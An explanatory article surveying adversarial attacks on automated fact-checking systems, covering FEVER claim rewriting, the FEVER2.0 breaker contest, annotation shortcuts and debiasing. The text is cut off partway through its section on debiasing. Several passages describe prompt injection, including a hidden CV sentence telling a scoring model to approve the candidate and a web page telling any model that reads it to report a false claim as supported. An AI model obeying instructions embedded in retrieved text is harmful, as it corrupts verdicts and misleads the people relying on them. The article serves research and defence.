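# Adversarial Examples and Prompt Injection: How Fact-Checking Systems and Language Models Are Fooled

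## How fact-checkers and language models read text, and what an attack on them is

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake that a careful person would not. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of doing its assigned task. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in image recognition, where changes to pixels too small for people to notice could make a model mislabel a picture. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when developers had started to build applications on large language models. Both kinds of attack threaten automated fact-checkers, which compare a statement with evidence and report whether the evidence supports it. Anyone spreading a false story has a reason to want this software to approve it. Because each test claim comes with a known answer, researchers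 can count how often an attack works.

### The fact-checking pipeline

People at organisations such as PolitiFact check claims by hand, and one claim can take a professional several hours or even days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*). Most automated systems follow a design that Vlachos and Riedel proposed in 2014, which breaks the job into a chain of smaller language tasks.

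A fact-checking system first finds a claim to check. "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" is worth checking because the public would want to know whether it is true, while "water is wet" is not. Other sentences cannot be checked, either because nobody can collect evidence on them ("I woke up at 7 am today") or because they are opinions ("cubist art is beautiful"). The system then retrieves evidence from an encyclopaedia, a document collection or the web, and uses it to give a verdict on the claim. Some systems also write a justification, which explains how the evidence led to the verdict.

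Guo and colleagues prefer the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the system doesn't assess the evidence itself. Most of the approaches in their survey assume that a source, such as Wikipedia or search engine results, is trustworthy, and count a claim as true if it agrees with that source. An attacker who can change the source can therefore change the verdict without changing the claim.

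Most research on attacks uses FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims described by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018). Annotators took sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and turned them into short claims about a single fact. They then wrote altered versions by negating a claim, swapping one name for another, or making the statement more general or more specific. In a separate step, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they also recorded the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label. Some claims require evidence from more than one page. To support a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a system needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's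 population rank.

The NotEnoughInfo label is for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute, and annotators were told to apply it strictly. For example, if the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence calls Shakira a Colombian singer, they were advised to choose NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships. The label should depend on what the sentences establish, without help from the reader's general knowledge.

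Thorne and colleagues also built the first system for the task. It ranked Wikipedia pages by the words they shared with the claim, giving more weight to rare words, and ranked the sentences on those pages similarly. The best sentences went to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to assign one of the three verdicts. The system chose the right label 50.91% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. It scored 31.87% on a stricter measure, which counts a correct Supported or Refuted verdict only if the system also found a complete set of the right sentences. Picking the sentences was the hardest step. Later classifiers did much better, but they too learned from FEVER's training claims, including accidental patterns in how the annotators wrote.

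### From trained classifiers to language models that search

FEVER's claims are artificial, and researchers have since begun using real ones. For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, and annotated each with questions and answers based on evidence from the web. The dataset has a fourth verdict, for claims that have conflicting evidence or are technically true but leave out important context. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), a study of fact-checking agents, uses AVeriTeC as its main benchmark and treats it as a more reliable test than FEVER under realistic conditions.

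Many fact-checking systems now run on a large language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can follow written instructions without special training for each task. In *DEFAME*, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024) describe one such system. Given a claim, the model first plans searches for the missing information. The software runs them, using web search, image search, reverse image search (which finds pages that carry a given picture) and a tool that estimates where a photograph was taken. The model then adds a summary of the useful findings to a running report, reasons about the claim step by step and picks a verdict. If the verdict is that there is not enough information, the process returns to planning, for up to three rounds in all. Finally, the model condenses the report into a short justification with links.

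InFact is a version of DEFAME that the same team adapted for a competition on AVeriTeC, where it came first among 21 systems. It breaks a claim into a series of questions and answers each one from the evidence. For example, the claim that a minister closed forty hospitals in one year leads to questions about how many hospitals closed, when they closed and who decided to close them.

With DEFAME's search, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 70.5% accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, compared with 62.1% on its own with no evidence. The lower figure is barely better than always answering "Refuted", which would score 61% because 305 of the 500 claims carry that label. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports only 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence on the same claims, and 72.4% for InFact; differences in the prompts may explain the gap between the two figures for GPT-4o alone. The clearest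 comparison comes from 300 newer claims, which fact-checkers reviewed after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o alone scored 35.2% on these, while DEFAME scored 69.7%.

Such a checker depends heavily on the pages it fetches when it checks claims about recent events. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that some of these pages may be unreliable. Their system has no credibility ratings of its own and relies on a variety of sources and the search engine's internal checks.

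The fetched pages also reach the model in the same form as its instructions. Software cuts all text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents as one continuous sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tags that developers use to mark whether text comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as web search, and so how much authority it should have. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and nothing forces the model to follow them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that the model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions. In the article's example, a recruiter's system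 asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it.

DEFAME has the same kind of vulnerability because, when its model summarises a web page, the prompt contains both the developer's request for a summary and the page's text. A classifier trained on FEVER also reads outside text, but it can only return one of three labels and was not trained to follow instructions.

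### Why text is harder to alter than images

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker has chosen. Images are easy to modify this way because pixels are numbers. An attacker can shift thousands of them by tiny amounts, using the model's own mathematics to calculate which shifts affect the prediction most. But words are discrete, so an attacker can't shift "born" slightly towards "died". Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, point out that changing a single token may change the correct answer or make the sentence ungrammatical.

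They illustrate this with a FEVER claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. According to Wikipedia, Peter Yates directed it and D'Antoni produced it, so the correct verdict is Refuted. One of their rewrites reads "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". The wording is clumsy, but the meaning and the verdict are unchanged. Another rewrite adds the word "not", which changes the correct verdict to Supported. Both rewrites can be used in a test, as long as the tester records the new verdict for the second. Otherwise, a model that reads it correctly will be marked wrong.

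Label preservation is the requirement that the verdict labelled as correct for a claim must still be correct after the claim is altered. Automatic methods often violate it. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) examines triggers, short word sequences that push a model towards one answer on many different inputs, and reports that adding them to a claim often inverts its meaning. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that includes the same work, gives the example of "none". Adding this word to a supported claim reliably changed a model's verdict from Supported to Refuted, but the altered claim may well be false, in which case the model is right.

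In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined leading attacks on language-processing models, not only on fact-checkers. Many of the altered sentences no longer meant the same as the originals, and 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. When the team tightened the limits on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, which means most of their apparent success had come from damaging the sentences.

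### Access and success

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of this and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Some attackers fall in between, knowing the type of model but not the numerical values it has learned. White-box tests help find the worst case. Black-box attacks are the more practical threat, since they need only the access that any ordinary user has. An attacker may not need even that access to target a checker that searches the web, and can instead publish a page for it to find.

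The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets a result defined in advance. Each study defines its own result, so two rates are seldom directly comparable. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 attacks, lists one version that counts only cases where the attack reverses the verdict as intended. It separately lists the system fail rate, which counts every wrong verdict the attack causes. Suppose someone attacks 100 claims that a checker had judged correctly, and 40 verdicts flip to the opposite while another 15 change to NotEnoughInfo. The attack success rate is then 40% and the system fail rate is 55%.

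Thorne and Vlachos use a measure that accounts for label preservation. They multiply the tested systems' average error rate on an attacker's claims by the share of those claims that meet the rules on grammar and correct labels. If the systems fail on 60% of the valid claims but only half of the submitted claims are valid, the attack scores 30%. A checker that is right 70% of the time is wrong on 30 claims in 100 before anyone attacks it, so a study also has to separate those errors from the ones that the attack produced.

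### Four kinds of attack on one claim

Liu and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker alters. Of the 53 attacks in their survey, 38 change the claim, 13 change the evidence, and two produce new pairs of claim and evidence. Published defences addressed only 13 of the 53 attacks. Checkers built on language models are also open to injected instructions, a fourth kind of attack that is not among the survey's categories.

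An invented example shows how the four differ. The claim is "The Tarrow Dam opened in 1962", but the encyclopaedia gives the year as 1958, so the correct verdict is Refuted.

An attack on the claim changes its wording but not the encyclopaedia, perhaps to "It was in 1962 that the Tarrow Dam first opened". The new wording states the same facts, so the attack has worked if the checker now answers Supported. The attacker could also target the search step by replacing the dam's name with an obscure local one, so that the checker finds no relevant page and answers NotEnoughInfo. Replacing the name with "a dam" would not be a valid attack, because it would change the claim's meaning and make it true, since some dam almost certainly opened in 1962.

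An attack on the evidence leaves the claim unchanged. The attacker publishes a false local history that dates the opening to 1962, or edits the genuine article so that a search no longer finds it. A checker that retrieves only the false history will answer Supported, and will have reasoned correctly from that page. This fits the usual definition of an adversarial example poorly, because a careful person who saw only the same page would make the same mistake. People do better when they look further and ask who wrote the page.

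The attack on the pair is more like a test of the model than anything an outsider would do to a running service. A tester writes a second claim, "The Tarrow Dam opened in 1958", and a second piece of evidence that gives the year as 1962. These also contradict each other, so the verdict is again Refuted. Matching each claim with the other's evidence gives two more pairs, both Supported. Each claim now appears once with each verdict, so a model that judges by the wording of the claim alone will get half of the four pairs wrong.

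An attacker who injects an instruction doesn't need to say anything false about the dam. A page that the checker is likely to retrieve can give the correct year, 1958, and contain a passage telling any language model that reads it to report the claim as supported. A person would see that the passage is irrelevant to when the dam opened, but a model that obeys it will return Supported, even though the same page gives the year that refutes the claim.

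## Rewording claims to fool trained fact-checkers

The simplest attack on a fact-checker rewords the claim and leaves the evidence unchanged. In 2019, Thorne and Vlachos tried this on the four top scorers from the first FEVER contest in 2018 and two versions of the original FEVER baseline. All six systems relied on small classifiers trained on FEVER's own claims. Newer checkers use far more capable language models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments remain useful because they separate errors in finding the evidence for a reworded claim from errors in interpreting that evidence.

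### Sixty-five rewriting rules

Thorne and Vlachos suspected that FEVER's annotators had reused a small number of sentence patterns. They counted pairs of neighbouring words in the training claims and found that "is a", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" were among the most frequent. They then wrote 65 rules that each match a common pattern and turn the claim into a sentence unlike those in the training data.

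Of the 65 rules, 23 keep the claim's meaning, 19 simply negate it, and 23 negate it and rearrange it as well. The three groups of rules turn the false claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed *Bullitt* into sentences like these:

| Type of rule | New claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt | Refuted |
| Simple negation | Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni | Supported |
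| Complex negation | There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni | Supported |

The same Wikipedia sentence settles all three, so nobody had to look for new evidence. For negated claims, the method swaps the labels Supported and Refuted, which can produce a wrong label. One rule turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born", which is false of any real person, whether or not the original claim gave the right birthplace. If the original was Refuted, the swap labels the new claim Supported when it should still be Refuted.

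Of the 9,999 claims in the development set, 2,708 matched a pattern, and the rules turned them into 29,495 new claims. Few of these were labeled NotEnoughInfo, so Thorne and Vlachos discarded claims at random until the three verdicts were equally common. Every system did worse on the new claims than on the originals. Accuracy fell from 50.5% to 39.2% for the baseline, from 68.0% to 38.8% for a system called Athene, and from 71.2% to 49.2% for the system that had won the 2018 contest.

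### Misread evidence and missing evidence

Thorne and Vlachos also tested the two baseline classifiers without the search step by giving them the correct evidence directly. Accuracy still fell by about 20 points for both, so bad searches cannot explain all the errors. One of these classifiers lost only 11 points as part of the full baseline system, because the system's search was so poor that it was right only half the time before the claims were reworded and had fewer correct answers to lose.

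Negation reduced accuracy the most. With correct evidence supplied, the simpler classifier's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 76.8% on claims that kept their meaning, from 89.0% to 57.0% on simple negations, and from 88.5% to 48.9% on complex ones. Every negated claim in this test was either Supported or Refuted, so guessing randomly between the two would have been about as accurate as the classifier on complex negations.

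Thorne and Vlachos suggest that the models relied on how many words a claim shared with the evidence, a habit that models can learn from biased training data. The claim "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Peter Yates" shares most of its important words with the evidence that refutes it, so a classifier that treats shared words as agreement will label it Supported. That is a failure of basic reasoning, because the classifier ignores how "not" changes the meaning. The 12-point loss on claims reworded without changing their meaning looks more like trouble with unfamiliar wording, since the step from evidence to verdict was unchanged.

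Rewording the claims only slightly weakened the search step in most systems. The rules tend to reorder words and add very common ones, which makes little difference to a search that matches distinctive words. Recall, the share of the correct evidence sentences that a system finds, fell by only 2 to 6 percentage points for most systems, but it fell by 20 points for one called Papelo, from 68.7% to 48.5%.

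Papelo fetches articles by matching words, as the other systems do, but selects sentences differently. It passes every sentence from several articles to a classifier, which compares each one separately with the claim (Malon, 2019, *Team Papelo*). The classifier therefore helps find the evidence as well as making the final judgement. When a claim's wording differed from that of the training claims, the classifier often labelled the right sentence as unrelated, so the system discarded it. The sentences that Papelo kept were correct 96.6% of the time.

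When Papelo had no evidence, it usually answered NotEnoughInfo, and the scoring rules favored this answer. The FEVER score, the stricter measure that also checks a system's evidence, requires none for NotEnoughInfo. A program that always gave that answer would score 33.3% on a balanced set. On the reworded claims, the two baseline systems scored 18.7% and 21.6%, and Athene scored 34.1%. Papelo's FEVER score fell by 14.8 points on the claims that kept their meaning, the smallest loss among the four leading systems. On complex negations, where NotEnoughInfo was never correct, its score fell from 66.4% to 28.8%, the largest loss of any system.

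Athene had nearly the opposite problem. It still found about 86% of the evidence, but answered Supported to most of the reworded claims.

### Potency and resilience

Thorne and Vlachos built their measures of attacks on the FEVER score, so a correct verdict without the evidence it needs counts as wrong. For a system *s* and an attack *a*:

FEVER(*s*, *a*) = number of claims in *a* that *s* gets right ÷ number of claims in *a*

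The potency of an attack is the average share of its claims that the systems get wrong:

Potency(*a*) = average over all systems *s* of [1 − FEVER(*s*, *a*)]

Adjusted potency scales this by *r*(*a*), the share of the claims that are grammatical and correctly labelled:

Adjusted potency(*a*) = *r*(*a*) × Potency(*a*)

Thorne and Vlachos tried out the scoring on 1,000 claims that their rules had produced. They inspected 300 of the claims and accepted 270, or 90%. Of the 30 they rejected, 21 called a person "it". The potency was 62.58%, so the adjusted potency was 0.90 × 62.58%, or 56.32%.

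The rewording accounts for only about 17 of the 62.58 points, because unmodified FEVER claims already had a potency of 45.48% on the same systems. After adjustment the gap narrows to about 12 points, because 97% of the unmodified claims were acceptable. The 45.48% is high partly because the average includes the two baseline systems, which failed on roughly 70% of unmodified claims.

Resilience is the matching score for a system. Thorne and Vlachos first defined it as a system's FEVER score on all the accepted claims from every attack together. In November 2019, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, changed it to a weighted average, in which attacks with more valid claims count for more:

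Resilience(*s*) = sum of [*r*(*a*) × FEVER(*s*, *a*)] ÷ sum of *r*(*a*), with both sums over all attacks *a*

Papelo, for instance, scored 56.36% on rule-based claims and 44.24% on automatic paraphrases. The second score is much weaker evidence, because only 34% of the paraphrases were valid, compared with 89.5% of the rule-based claims. Papelo had come fourth in the original contest, but its resilience over five sets of altered claims was 58.66%, the highest of the six systems.

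The same study compared the hand-written rules, by then reduced to 61, with two automatic methods. One replaced nouns and adjectives with related words from a dictionary database, then translated the sentence into another language and back. The other, called SEARs, searched for small word replacements that changed a particular model's verdict.

| Claims | Average failure rate | Valid claims | Adjusted potency |
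|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, best version | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The paraphrases caused the most failures but ranked last, well behind unaltered claims. Many used a synonym for the wrong sense of a word or replaced a name with a pronoun, which left the checker with no name to look up. SEARs often changed "a" to "the" or deleted "only", and either edit can change the correct verdict.

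Multiplying by the share of valid claims is a rough correction. Thorne and colleagues inspected only about 100 claims per method, and the failure rates include invalid claims, for which an answer scored as wrong may be right. About 66% of the paraphrases were invalid, so in principle they could account for the entire 65.64% failure rate. A stricter test would discard the invalid claims first and measure failures on the rest.

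### The build-it, break-it, fix-it contest

The second FEVER contest opened the attacks to outside teams. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes its three phases. "Builders" submitted fact-checking systems, "breakers" wrote claims to defeat them, and "fixers" used half of those claims to improve a system before a final test on the other half. Breakers had black-box access to the eight systems through a website, where they could submit 50 claims twice a day and see how each system scored. The organisers then checked the submitted claims for grammar and correct labels.

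Three breaker teams met the requirements, and all of them scored higher than an updated version of the rewriting rules, which had an adjusted potency of 49.68%. TMLab did best, with 66.83%. It gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, keywords and text from two linked Wikipedia pages, and the model wrote claims that combined material from both. People then labelled the claims and added the evidence.

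The second-placed team, from Columbia University, scored 55.79%. In *DeSePtion*, Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) explain that they wanted claims closer to those journalists check, which often contain several facts or depend on dates. FEVER has few such claims. In its development set, 83% of the Supported and Refuted claims needed only one piece of evidence. An earlier system by some of the same researchers had found 86% of the evidence when a claim needed one sentence, but only 17% when it needed two and 3% when it needed more.

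The team therefore wrote "multi-hop" claims, which need facts from more than one page. They extended a claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy by adding that its director was a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. The system has to identify the director and then look up his nationality. Other claims replaced a date with a calculation, so that "in 2001" became "4 years before 2005". The hardest combined both problems, as in the claim that the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state. To support this, a system must identify William Henry Harrison, find the years of his death (1841) and Indiana's statehood (1816), and compare them.

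*FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* (Kim and Allan, 2019) describes the third team's attacks, which include numerical claims about land area. One is that Nerva, a town in Spain, is larger than the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. According to its Wikipedia page, Nerva is in the province of Huelva. The Huelva page gives the province's area as 10,148 square kilometres, compared with 308,252 for Madhya Pradesh. The claim must be false, since a town cannot be larger than its province, but nothing in it would lead a search to the Huelva page.

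The contest report gives average results for the eight systems on valid claims of each type:

| Attack | Valid claims | Correct verdict | Correct verdict with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 130 | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| Changed dates | 94 | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| Multi-hop with dates | 24 | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Area comparisons | 38 | 16.1% | 0% |
| Facts mixed by GPT-2 | 44 | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| Paraphrased Wikipedia sentences | 9 | 43.1% | 0% |

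No system returned the correct verdict with the complete evidence for any of the area comparisons. The zero score may therefore not reflect a failure of reasoning, as the test provides little evidence about whether a system with all three facts could have drawn the conclusion. TMLab's paraphrases also exposed weak retrieval. The team rewrote Wikipedia sentences in words borrowed from other texts, and the systems often gave the correct verdict but never found the right evidence. There were only nine of these claims, so the exact percentage is unreliable. For the mixed facts, the two scores are close, so systems that gave the correct verdict usually found the evidence too, but the figures don't show how many of the wrong verdicts followed a failed search.

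Kim and Allan's submission also shows how hard it is to write valid attacks by hand. Their claims had a potency of 79.66%, but the organisers accepted only 64.71% of them, which reduced the adjusted score to 51.54%. The worst group of claims was about things that Wikipedia calls unclear. One such claim was that Arnold Droz-Farny proved a certain theorem in 1899, although Wikipedia says it is unclear whether he had a proof. Kim and Allan labelled these claims NotEnoughInfo, but the annotators disagreed with most of the labels and accepted only 3 of the 20 claims they examined.

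All the systems scored far lower on the attacks than on ordinary FEVER claims. The builder with the best ordinary score, 68.46%, had a resilience of 35.82%. Papelo again had the highest resilience, 37.31%, although its ordinary score of 57.36% beat only the baseline's. Its tendency to answer NotEnoughInfo may partly explain its resilience, since the breakers had to include equal numbers of claims for each of the three verdicts.

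### Repairing one system

Only the Columbia team entered the repair phase. Its first repair used a pointer network to choose pages one at a time, so that each choice can depend on the earlier ones. For the claim that *Honeymoon* is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant, the old system had fetched the page about honeymoons. The repaired system found the pages for the album and for Lana Del Rey, Grant's stage name.

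A second pointer network picks up to five evidence sentences and gives a provisional verdict after each. Hidey and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya. Evidence that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii doesn't refute the claim by itself, so the first verdict should be NotEnoughInfo. Once the system also has a sentence that identifies him as her husband, the verdict should change to Refuted. The system averages the verdict probabilities from these steps to get its final verdict.

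The team added arithmetic to handle dates. Given a claim that Soviet Latvia was part of the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009", the program calculates the year as 2012, compares it with 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, and answers Refuted.

Hidey and colleagues measured the old and repaired systems on their own attacks, recording how often each found the evidence and how often it gave the correct verdict. These figures separate search problems from reading problems better than the contest averages do:

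| Attack | Evidence found, before and after | Correct verdict, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims joined by "and" | 92.0% → 92.0% | 17.0% → 40.7% |
| Changed dates | 79.6% → 79.6% | 31.0% → 53.5% |
| Multi-hop | 29.1% → 45.4% | 55.8% → 33.7% |
| Multi-hop with dates | 10.3% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 3.3% |
| Replaced words | 65.7% → 75.7% | 33.3% → 29.8% |

When a claim joined two statements, both systems nearly always had the evidence, so the errors came from failing to combine two findings into one verdict. For example, the claim that Janet Leigh "was from New York and was an author" should get NotEnoughInfo, because her Wikipedia page confirms that she was an author but doesn't mention New York. The systems also reasoned poorly about changed dates, and simple arithmetic corrected many of those errors.

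Word replacement, by contrast, swaps words for closely related ones, such as "leader" for "chief", and keeps the swaps that fool a trained model. The reasoning needed stays the same and the evidence was usually available, so unfamiliar wording is the most likely cause of the errors. The repairs did not improve the verdicts.

The multi-hop result is odd because the repaired system found more of the evidence but gave fewer correct verdicts. Hidey and colleagues suspect that the model was learning patterns in the claims or in the mix of verdicts rather than how claims relate to evidence. The old system may also have got some verdicts right for the wrong reasons, since it was correct on 56% of these claims but found the evidence for only 29%. Liu and colleagues also warn in their survey that better retrieval doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

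When the claims combined several pages with dates, both systems mostly failed at the search. Even a successful search wasn't always enough. One claim was that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held. The repaired system found the pages on the tournament and the player, Bobby Orr, but could not work out that his birth year, 1948, came before 1976.

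In the final test, the repairs raised the system's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%, still just below Papelo's. Its score on ordinary claims rose from 67.08% to 68.80%. Kim and Allan report a jump from 32.92% to 68.80%, but this compares resilience before the repairs with the ordinary score after them. Resilience actually rose by 3.69 points, on a test that was partly familiar to the Columbia team because it had written 501 of the 1,180 claims. Hidey and colleagues acknowledge that a system like theirs may need a separate repair for each type of attack as attackers change their methods.

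### Claims in everyday speech

A claim can defeat a checker without anyone intending an attack. In conversation, people add filler, opinions and questions, as in "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006." Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?* by rewriting FEVER's claims in this style. They trained a language model on conversations about Wikipedia topics, had it write hundreds of versions of each claim, and discarded most of them, using software to remove versions that copied the original, lost important names or appeared to change the meaning. They then checked all the Supported and Refuted claims in the test set by hand.

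One widely used retriever looks for Wikipedia pages whose titles match words in the claim. It found the right documents for 90.0% of the original claims but only 72.2% of the colloquial ones. The pages it fetched most often included "It", "I", "You" and the page for the band Yes. A second retriever turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares those lists. It found the right documents for 84.0% of the original claims and 79.6% of the colloquial ones. Much of the first retriever's drop therefore came from the way it matched words.

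The strongest complete system dropped from 73.8% to 60.9% accuracy. Its classifier still fell from 77.5% to 67.7% when given the correct evidence, so retrieval was not the only problem. Unfamiliar style cannot fully explain the remaining loss, because the researchers had trained a separate version of each system on colloquial claims. Some of the rewritten claims may have had the wrong labels. In a check of 100 examples, people agreed with the recorded verdict for 82% of the colloquial claims that passed the software's filters, compared with 96% of the originals. The team had corrected much of the test set, but wrong labels in the training claims could still have made the classifier worse.

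Informal wording still causes similar problems. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that slang and hashtags in social-media posts about the climate share few keywords with scientific articles, and that recent systems often answer NotEnoughInfo even when the evidence settles the claim. One remedy is to rewrite the claim in explicit, formal language before searching. But *BiCon-Gate* (2026), a study of fact-checking in dialogue, notes that this step can introduce errors. If the software replaces "he" with the wrong person's name, the checker may find good evidence and give a correct verdict, but on the altered claim instead of the original.

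## Shortcuts learned in training and the words that exploit them

Thorne and Vlachos suspected that fact-checking models had learned patterns in FEVER's claims instead of learning to compare a claim with its evidence. Hiding the evidence directly tests this, because a classifier given only the claim should do little better than guessing. Schuster, Shah and colleagues ran this test in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), using BERT, a Google language model that researchers often turned into classifiers. Given only the claims, BERT chose the right verdict 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the classifier from the system that won the first FEVER contest, was also given the evidence and did only about 8 percentage points better than BERT.

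*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports almost the same figure, 61.5%, for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. When RoBERTa had to choose only between Supported and Refuted, it was right 79.1% of the time without any evidence.

### Phrases that give away the verdict

Schuster and colleagues looked for phrases in the training claims that went with a particular verdict. A simple percentage is misleading here, since a phrase that occurs only once always has a perfect record. They used local mutual information (LMI), which also takes account of how common a phrase is. For a phrase *w* and a verdict *l*:

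LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log[*p*(*l* | *w*) ÷ *p*(*l*)]

The first term is how often the phrase and the verdict occur together, as a share of all phrases counted. The second compares the verdict's share among claims with that phrase to its share overall. "Did not" ranked first for Refuted, and most of the other top phrases were also negative:

| Phrase | Refuted, training claims | Refuted, development claims |
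|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |

The pattern comes from the annotators, who could easily make a true sentence false by adding "did not". Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on its examples, and linking "did not" with Refuted reduces those errors. Ordinary tests do not expose this shortcut because the same kind of annotators wrote the test claims, so it works there too.

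This is why a small change in wording can reverse a verdict. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that the television series *Shadowhunters* did not begin its second season in March 2016. The evidence shows that the season began in January 2017, so the claim is Supported, but "did not" pushes the model towards Refuted. Anyone who has studied the training data can write such claims without access to the model.

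A claim-only model might also do well because it encodes facts about the world. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training two versions of an older model, InferSent, on the claims. One started with word representations learned from a large body of text, which contain some general knowledge, and scored 57.3%. The other started with random representations and scored 54.1%, so knowledge added only about 3 points. It would be a poor substitute for evidence anyway, because facts change. The claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when she won one.

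### Giving every claim both verdicts

To remove the shortcut from the test, Schuster and colleagues built a "symmetric" set. As in the Tarrow Dam example, they gave each FEVER pair a second claim and second piece of evidence that stated the opposite facts, then swapped the evidence. One set of four, slightly reworded, looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He spent 13 seasons as the Lakers' point guard | Refuted |
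| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | His only team was the Giants | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | His only team was the Giants | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He spent 13 seasons as the Lakers' point guard | Supported |

The sentence about the Giants is false, but the task is only to judge each claim against the evidence supplied. Each claim appears once with each verdict, so a model that is given only the claim gets exactly half of the four pairs right and can't do better by relying on "did not" or any other phrase.

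The team expanded 239 FEVER pairs into 956 in this way. Two people independently labelled 285 of them and agreed with the intended verdict 94% of the time. NSMN's score fell from 81.8% on ordinary Supported and Refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs. BERT's score fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and the score of a third classifier, ESIM, fell from 80.8% to 55.9%.

The classifiers were probably using the evidence to some extent, even though these scores are close to 50%. The scores cover only the new pairs, and leaving out the originals upsets the balance. A claim-only model that was right about the original pair would get just one of the three new pairs right, or 33%, and the classifiers did better than that.

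The method also works in Chinese and without human writers. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 wrote similar pairs for a Chinese fact-checking dataset. A strong Chinese model's accuracy fell from 86.69% on the original dataset to 57.84% on the new pairs.

### Training models not to use the shortcut

Schuster and colleagues considered a large symmetric training set too expensive to write, so they changed the weight of each existing example. Suppose 100 training claims contain "did not", of which 80 are Refuted, 10 Supported and 10 NotEnoughInfo. If each of the 20 exceptions counts eight times, the phrase no longer predicts the verdict. Real claims contain many overlapping phrases, so a program searches for weights that make the phrases as uninformative as possible overall, with a penalty for large weights.

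After this reweighting, Refuted claims made up 35% of the weighted total for "did not", down from 83%. BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, but its accuracy on ordinary claims fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. Some loss is expected because the shortcut gives correct answers on ordinary claims.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a method called product of experts, which does not need a list of phrases. It trains a claim-only model, *B*, alongside the main model, *M*, and multiplies their probabilities for each verdict *y*:

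*p*(*y*) = *p*<sub>B</sub>(*y*) × *p*<sub>M</sub>(*y*) ÷ sum over all verdicts *k* of [*p*<sub>B</sub>(*k*) × *p*<sub>M</sub>(*k*)]

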